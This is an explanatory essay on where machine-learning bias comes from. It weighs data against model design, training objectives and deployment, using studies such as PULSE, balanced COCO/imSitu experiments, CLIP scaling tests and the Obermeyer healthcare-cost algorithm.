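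The poor result for prevalence is surprising, because Makar and D'Amour's theory predicts a benefit for this kind of bias. The adversarial method may have done poorly because it is designed to produce independence. In Makar and D'Amour's pneumonia experiment, a penalty designed for the same purpose led the network to use sex in the opposite direction. Other methods may do better, as rebalancing did in Müller and Berens's experiment.

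The fairness objection is strongest when a model will serve the same population it was trained on, because removing an attribute can then equalise rates but can't be expected to improve accuracy for any group. When the population will change, the benefit depends on the kind of bias and on how visible the attribute is. Jones and colleagues point out that this is hard to check in advance. Researchers rarely know every bias in a real dataset, and if they had unbiased data for a proper test, they could train on those data instead.

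## Whether better data removes the bias

Experiments show that data have a large influence on bias, but several kinds of bias remain after developers balance or enlarge a dataset. Many developers see bias as a fault in the data and try to fix it by collecting better examples. Critics reply that bias also comes from the design of a model, the labels it learns from and how people use its output.

### The argument over PULSE

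In June 2020, researchers at Duke University released PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated photograph of a face into a sharp one. PULSE searches the faces that an image generator called StyleGAN can produce for one that would match the pixelated photograph if shrunk to the same size. VentureBeat reports that when a user gave PULSE a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man. It also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave Asian women white features.

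Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training photographs, which came from Flickr and showed mainly white people. He wrote that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would have made everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades* who then worked at Google, objected in a post that the AI Incident Database preserves: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

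Their positions were closer than these posts suggest. According to The Gradient, an online magazine that collected the exchange, LeCun said he had meant only this case, and he listed five causes of bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its objective and its deployment. But he argued that modern networks learn their own features, which leaves data as the main cause. He wrote that choosing one type of network over another would not bias a system towards particular kinds of people. He thought the most efficient remedy was to train on equal numbers of examples from each category.

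Gebru referred him to a tutorial in which she argued that fairness involves society as well as datasets and mathematics. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is* (2021) describes a case where the outcome depended on how people used a system. Judges in Kentucky were more likely to reject an algorithm's recommendation to grant bail when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white. Better training data would not have changed how the judges responded.

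PULSE's developers also blamed unbalanced data. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that when they trained the system on a more diverse collection, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%, so more diverse data did not make the results equal.

The training objective matters too, because many different faces match the same pixelated image. Suppose that 70% of the matching faces in the training data have a skin brightness of 0.8 and 30% have a brightness of 0.3. The output depends on what the developers ask the model to do:

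- If it minimises the squared error, it predicts the mean brightness, 0.65.
- If it minimises the absolute error, it predicts the median, 0.8.
- If it picks a matching face at random, it produces dark skin 30% of the time.

The researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi made a similar objection to LeCun but expected absolute error to produce more Black faces, whereas in this example it produces none.

### How training choices affect rare groups

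Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, argues that design choices can cause or worsen bias. She warns that two such choices, the length of training and the use of differential privacy, can affect accuracy for groups with few examples.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can influence a model. A common method caps how much each example can change the weights, then adds random noise. The cap mainly affects examples that the model gets wrong, because they would otherwise change the weights most.

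The earlier invented example of 1,000 photographs shows how this could strengthen a shortcut. The 50 counter-examples stopped the cue's weight from growing once the network was 95% confident. If developers cap each photograph's force at 0.1, the counter-examples' total force is at most 5, instead of 47.5. Ignoring the noise, the weight then keeps growing until the network is about 99.5% confident, so the network relies more on the cue even though the data are the same.

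Hooker also doubts that developers can fix the data completely. As *Bias in the Machine* summarises her argument, they would need to know in advance which sensitive attributes lead to harm and have complete, reliable labels for those attributes. Developers rarely have that knowledge or such labels.

### Balancing men and women

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested the remedy that LeCun later proposed. They trained networks to recognise objects or activities, but not gender, in the COCO and imSitu photographs from the earlier research on bias amplification. They then measured how much the networks' answers revealed about the gender of the person in the picture.

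To do this, they trained a second network, the "attacker", to predict the person's gender from the first network's scores for each object or activity, and called its accuracy "leakage". The attacker's data had equal numbers of men and women, so chance accuracy was 50%.

Some leakage is unavoidable if the true labels are linked to gender. In COCO, for instance, women appear more often than men in photographs of plates. The researchers therefore trained another attacker on the true labels, after adding random errors to make them as inaccurate as the network's answers. They defined bias amplification as the leakage from the network's answers minus the leakage from these altered labels.

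In the balanced datasets, each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women.

| Gender guessed from | COCO: original | COCO: balanced | imSitu: original | imSitu: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| True labels with random errors | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Network's answers | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification (percentage points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

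Balancing almost removed the link between gender and the true labels. It reduced leakage from the network's answers by about 7 points on COCO and 2 on imSitu, but it did not reduce amplification. Balancing also meant discarding 73% of COCO's training images, and the networks became less accurate.

The amplification figures may be somewhat too high. The attacker that predicted gender from the network's answers was given detailed scores, while the attacker that used the true labels was given only whether each label applied. Detailed scores can reveal gender through differences too small to change any of the network's decisions.

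Wang and colleagues think the remaining leakage comes from features that nobody labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in cooking scenes and are more often with women. A network that treats children as a sign of cooking will predict "cooking" too often for women. Developers could balance the number of children as well, but only if they had labelled them.

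Another experiment supports this explanation. The attacker still predicted gender correctly 69.5% of the time when the researchers blacked out people's faces in COCO, and 64.0% of the time when they covered each person with a black box, so the surroundings must have contained clues. *DataComp* (2023), an image dataset project, reports that models trained on images with blurred faces could still classify faces by race, gender and age better than chance. Some faces had probably escaped the blurring, but skin colour and surroundings may also have helped.

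Changing the training method worked better than balancing the data. Adversarial training to remove gender from the network's features cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, with a small loss of accuracy. Adversarial training on balanced data reduced amplification further, to 2.5 points on COCO and 4.6 on imSitu, but accuracy fell much more.

### Traces of the camera

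Some cues are almost invisible to people, which makes them even harder to balance. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image processing leave in pixels. These traces can become shortcuts because people photograph different subjects in different ways. In one large web collection, for example, photographs of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

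The researchers tested whether such links cause networks to use the traces. They assigned each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, one of 22 settings for JPEG compression, which reduces the size of image files. They then varied how often images in a category had its assigned setting. As the link grew stronger, the network's features contained more information about the compression and about other traces, such as the make of camera. Changes in compression also interfered more with recognising the subject.

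Better data helped in a second experiment. Stojnić and colleagues built three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs that differed in how strongly the subject was linked to the camera settings. Models trained on the set with the weakest link recognised subjects best, and camera differences tended to affect their predictions least. To build that set, the researchers needed the camera settings for each photograph.

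Randomly blurring training images, changing their colours and turning some grey also weakened the shortcut without any balancing, making networks much less sensitive to the traces. A network trained this way was also better at recognising sketches, at 30.0% compared with 26.4%.

In another test, the researchers used an adversary to remove traces of compression from trained models, and the models also became less sensitive to other traces. Khani and Liang found the opposite with hair colour and earrings: removing one cue made a network rely slightly more on the other. Camera traces may behave differently because many are similar fine patterns in the pixels.

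Stojnić and colleagues did not study demographic groups. But if people in one group used a particular type of phone more often, the traces it leaves in images could reveal their group, even in a dataset with equal numbers from each group. Differences in X-ray equipment may reveal patients' race in a similar way.

### Generated images

Developers can also generate images their data lacks, such as images of blond men, or make two versions of a face that differ only in skin tone. In principle, this would break a link between the label and the attribute without discarding any real photographs. SAGE, described earlier, used generated images to improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

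But image generators learn from real photographs and can reproduce the correlations in them. For example, developers who used images from Balakrishnan and colleagues' generator to balance hair length could create a new link between long hair and beards.

Generated images can also contain camera traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network only on images from Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, and saved all the images with the same compression settings. The network was still about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers suggest that Stable Diffusion had learned to imitate the traces along with the subjects.

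### Searching for a fairer network

LeCun's claim that the choice of network does not favour particular people is harder to test, because a gap between groups can come from both the network and the data. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, compared face recognition networks trained on the same photographs. They trained 29 architectures with different settings, in 355 runs, on gender-balanced versions of two face collections, CelebA and VGGFace2.

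A network made an error if the image it ranked as most similar to a photograph showed someone else. The researchers also counted how many photographs of other people the network ranked above a photograph of the right person. Their main measure of unfairness, rank disparity, was the difference between the average count for men and the average count for women.

The gap varied widely between networks, and more accurate networks were not reliably fairer. Among those with an error rate below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2.

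Dooley and colleagues then searched automatically for a network that was both accurate and fair. They started from one of the best existing designs and allowed nine options for each of three operations in its repeated block, which gave 729 possible architectures. The search also varied the loss function, the learning rate and the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights).

On VGGFace2, the best network from the search was slightly fairer but slightly less accurate than the original design, with a rank disparity of 0.23 compared with 0.27 and an error rate of 3.66% compared with 3.56%. On CelebA, a network from the search had an error rate of 3.22% and a disparity of 1.96, compared with 11.30% and 4.6 for ArcFace, a standard method. The size of that improvement is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives ArcFace's error rate on CelebA as 4.35%.

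The paper's most striking result came from combining the search with a method that deliberately levels down the better-served group by randomly changing some of its training labels. The table shows the method's effect on the three networks that the search found for CelebA.

| Network | Error before | Disparity before | Error after | Disparity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC_000 | 3.25% | 2.18 | 5.20% | 0.03 |
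| SMAC_010 | 4.14% | 2.27 | 12.27% | 5.46 |
| SMAC_680 | 3.22% | 1.96 | 12.42% | 4.50 |

The gap almost disappeared in one network but more than doubled in the other two, so the disparity of 0.03 may have been partly due to chance.

Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in network architectures. Their experiments show that, with the same data, a network's design affects the size of a gap. But these results do not contradict LeCun's narrower claim that no type of network favours particular people, because rank disparity does not measure whether men or women do worse. The training photographs could also have differed in other ways, such as pose or make-up, and those differences may have affected some networks more than others.

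The researchers also cite earlier work in which untrained face recognition networks showed the same biases as trained ones. An untrained network cannot have learned a bias from data, but the test photographs could produce one if, for example, images of the same person varied more in one group than in another.

### Larger datasets

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested whether a larger dataset, rather than a more balanced one, would remove bias in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible label, and the model chooses the caption that fits best.

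The researchers compared models trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, with models of the same design trained on a collection of two billion. They tested the models on 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts with neutral expressions. The eight possible labels were "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often a smaller model (ViT-B-32) and a larger one (ViT-L-14) labelled men as criminals.

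| Men | Smaller model: 400 million | Smaller model: 2 billion | Larger model: 400 million | Larger model: 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99% | 80% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino | 98% | 51% | 2% | 71% |
| White | 89% | 33% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian | 89% | 10% | 0% | 29% |

With more data, the smaller model used the label less often for every group, but the gap between Black and white men grew from 10 to 46 percentage points. The larger model used the label more often for every group, and the gap grew from 4 to 16 points. In a third model, the gap narrowed from 26 to 23 points.

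For Black men, the average probability the larger model gave to "criminal" rose by 63 points while "suspicious person" fell by 65, so the extra data mainly replaced one insulting label with another. Its probability for "human being" rose by 50 points for Asian men but by 1 point for Black men. No model gave much probability to the animal labels, whichever dataset it was trained on.

These results depend heavily on the test. "Human being" was the only neutral label, and few people would use it to caption a portrait. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels or wording could reverse the results. The creators of the larger dataset also accepted images that matched their captions less closely, so the two datasets differed in more than size. The experiment shows that adding web data does not reliably reduce bias, but it does not show that size alone increases bias.

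*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) also found that the more data a CLIP model was trained on, the more its biases in rating faces resembled those of people. In tests with *FHIBE*, Sony's collection of photographs, another model, BLIP-2, disproportionately gave toxic responses linking people of African ancestry with crime.

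Including more languages does not balance web data either. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) examined 79,902 faces from the English and multilingual parts of a collection of about five billion images. In both parts, most faces were male and about 50% to 60% were white. The multilingual part was slightly more racially diverse but even more heavily male.

The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers used software to classify the faces. One program classified 57% to 61% of them as male, and another more than 70%. The first program is also less accurate at identifying the race of people who are not white, so the bias that such an audit is meant to measure can also affect its results.

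### How much of the bias is in the data

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined the link between data and models more directly. They used software to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M. They then calculated how often each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", appeared in captions of images showing only women rather than only men.

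For each word, they also measured whether CLIP models associated it more strongly with images of women or of men. The gender balance in the data explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on which images they used to test the model. It also explained 63% to 64% of the variation in the share of women in pictures that two versions of Stable Diffusion generated from the words.

This is good evidence for LeCun's view that data are a major source of bias. The percentage measures how well the data predict which words have a larger or smaller gender bias, so it does not mean that data caused about two thirds of the bias and the models the rest. If a model doubled the imbalance for every word, the data would explain 100% of the variation, even though half of the resulting bias would come from amplification. Conversely, some of the unexplained variation could come from the data,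 for instance through indirect links between words.

Girrbach and colleagues also found that some groups were overrepresented in images whose captions contained crime-related words. Compared with their share of the whole dataset, men appeared in these images 57% more often, people who looked Black 51% more often and people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often, while people who looked white appeared 22% less often. These captions may help explain why CLIP models label some groups as criminals. However, the researchers could not establish how racial bias passes from data to models, because too few captions linked the chosen words with people who were not white.

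To measure the effect of better data, researchers would have to change these associations in the dataset and retrain the models. Adding more images of Black people would not be enough if the new captions mentioned crime as often as the existing ones.

### Wrong labels and wrong targets

Changing the mix of examples cannot correct labels that are wrong more often for one group. In the earlier example, doctors recorded a quarter of ill women as healthy. If a hospital collected ten times as many X-rays of women, it would also collect ten times as many wrong labels, and a classifier would learn the doctors' mistakes more precisely. Giving women's X-rays more weight would also give the wrong labels more weight. The hospital would have to correct the labels, for instance by checking them against later test results.

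A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All?* describes a city that used a smartphone app to find potholes. People in poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to own smartphones, so the app recorded too few potholes there. If the city assigned repair crews using a model that perfectly predicted the app's records, it would send too few crews to those neighbourhoods.

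Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found this kind of error in an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm was meant to identify the patients with the greatest medical needs, but its developers trained it on healthcare spending rather than illness, as Monadical's *Technical solutions to tackle AI bias* explains. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to receive the same score.

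Balancing would not help, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two groups are the same size and equally ill, but a hospital spends $5,000 per illness on patients in group A and $3,000 on those in group B. An algorithm predicts these costs perfectly, and the hospital offers extra care to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $15,000. Patients in group A qualify with three illnesses, while those in group B need five. An audit that compared the predictions with actual spending would find nothing wrong.

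Preventing the algorithm from identifying a patient's group would help in this case. It would then predict the average cost, $4,000 per illness, and patients in both groups would qualify at four illnesses. But past medical bills or other features might still reveal the group. Training the algorithm to predict the number of illnesses instead would remove the disparity even if its inputs revealed each patient's group, as long as doctors diagnosed illness equally well in both groups.
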